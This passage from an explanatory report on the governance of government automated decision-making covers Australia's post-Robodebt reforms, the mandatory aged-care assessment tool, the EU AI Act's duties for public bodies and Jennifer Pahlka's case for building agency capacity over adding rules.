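- After the royal commission's report in July 2023, the government promised to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.
- It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary that August, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).
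- By March 2026 the office that drafts its bills was telling departments that a system needs express authority from Parliament to make an administrative decision under legislation. This advice is in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026).
- On 7 September 2026 an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The government was unlikely to support it because it was still preparing its own framework, according to an article on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026).

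The drafting rule gives Parliament a chance to debate automation before it starts, but Parliament can still authorize it without safeguards. A 2026 bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticized the bill for having so few safeguards in such a sensitive area. They want the law to state which decisions are safe to automate.

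Australia's aged care system shows why an appeal needs a person who can change the result. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has decided how much support an older person gets, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override the result, even when they thought it was wrong. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Some of these complaints may be unfounded and many people never complain, so the number doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. The Senate passed a bill to put assessors' professional judgment above the tool, but the lower house had not passed it when the article was published.

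iTnews also describes a study by Australia's information commissioner of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, and none had published a policy on how they used automation. A right of appeal is hard to use in those conditions.

Compensation helps the victim and can also change what an agency does beforehand. The hypothetical fraud tool from the discussion of contracts had an aggressive setting that caught 200 more frauds than the cautious one but delayed 6,000 more honest claims. If each fraud caught saves $2,000, the aggressive setting saves the agency an extra $400,000. But if the agency had to pay $100 for each honest claim it delayed, that setting would also add $600,000 in compensation, and the cautious setting would be cheaper.

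The payment would have to be automatic and come out of the agency's own budget. If people had to apply and only one in ten did, the extra cost would be $60,000, and the agency would choose the aggressive setting again. Putting things right after Robodebt cost taxpayers about A$2 billion, by Santow and Sacher's estimate, but most of that money was paid years after the officials had made their choices.

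### Duties in European law

Many of the protections described so far are in policies that a government can rewrite without asking the legislature. The European Union put its rules in a statute, the AI Act of 2024. Its high-risk category covers many uses of AI in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A public body that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to a regulator
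- register its use in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public for policing and migration
- assign human oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them

People will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. That would give claimants like those in Michigan a legal basis for demanding the reasons.

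Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Under the original Act, providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. Europe's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, but many people will wait years for the new rights.

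The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, much as Vought's memorandum does, and leaves standards bodies and companies to work out what that means. A statute can make the duty binding, but lawmakers don't know the right error rate for a particular tool any better than a president does.

The Act has other gaps. It does not cover military or national security uses. A provider can exempt a system from the high-risk category if the system does only narrow or preparatory work and doesn't pose a significant risk. This could lead to the same arguments as "principal basis" does in the United States, but the provider must document its reasons, and it cannot exempt systems that profile people. Each member state decides whether and how much regulators can fine public bodies, so a ministry that breaks the rules may pay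 nothing in some countries.

### Pahlka's case for better staff instead of more rules

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a former White House technology official, thinks adding mandates and safeguards often makes agencies worse at their jobs. She accepts that AI needs some limits, but objects to the way sensible rules become rigid as they pass down a bureaucracy, which she calls the "cascade of rigidity".

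Her main example is the US law on information security. Software teams are supposed to choose the relevant protections from a list of about 300. In practice, she writes, they routinely have to implement all of them. The managers who approve a launch usually can't judge which protections matter, and they know they will be blamed if the team skipped one and the system fails. Any one of these managers can stop the launch. The team then spends months on irrelevant protections and has less time for testing, so the software ends up less secure.

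She saw early signs of the same thing with AI. After new guidance came out, an official in charge of a health data program told researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation. Someone eventually corrected the mistake. She also feared that safeguards suited to a benefits tool, such as opt-outs and appeals, would apply to the software that the Postal Service has used since the 1960s to read handwritten addresses.

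Pahlka predicted that agencies would become too cautious, and events since then only partly support her. OPM's Adam Starr described such caution in federal hiring, but ICE used Mobile Fortify for months without completing the safeguards. Her explanation may still be right, because officials in both cases could have been avoiding what they expected their superiors to punish. When leaders punish delay, officials can rush to protect themselves. The Justice Department's standard sentence also looks like the empty compliance she describes.

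Her alternative is to build agencies' capacity to do the work themselves. For AI, she thinks agencies mostly need people who understand a program and can tell where an existing model would help, along with product managers and staff who can improve the data. They need few people who can build models. She would also let specialists assess job applicants in their own field. A personnel officer once rejected a security researcher who had beaten 600 rivals in a Pentagon contest, because his résumé did not seem to match the job description.

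She would also give agencies more flexible budgets and remove old controls before adding new ones. When congressional staff asked her how to force an agency to improve, she suggested asking what was holding it back. The obstacle was that the agency had almost no control over how it spent its money.

All this would cost money. An agency that tested 50 high-impact systems twice a year, at 20 working days per test, would need 2,000 days of work a year, or about nine full-time testers, plus more people to fix the problems they found. But many agencies have been losing staff, and some officials now cite the shortage as a reason to reduce human review.

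Pahlka's best evidence of success is Direct File, a free tax-filing service that the Internal Revenue Service built with an in-house team. In a survey, 90 percent of users rated it excellent or above average. She contrasts it with the Education Department's botched student aid form, which relied on traditional contracts. Two examples can't establish that in-house teams usually do better, and as far as she knew, neither project used AI. The government has since ended Direct File, so an agency can quickly lose this kind of capacity after building it.

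Skilled staff also need the people in charge to listen to them. In Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and the humanities grants, the government already had the expertise, but decision-makers went ahead without using it.

Some of the remedies are less likely than others to turn into the paperwork that Pahlka fears. A British official asks for a ministerial direction only when something seems wrong, and an auditor who rechecks 200 decisions creates little work for the people running the tool. Canada's questionnaire and the EU's documentation duties are more likely to become paperwork, because staff must fulfill them for every covered system, including those that work well.
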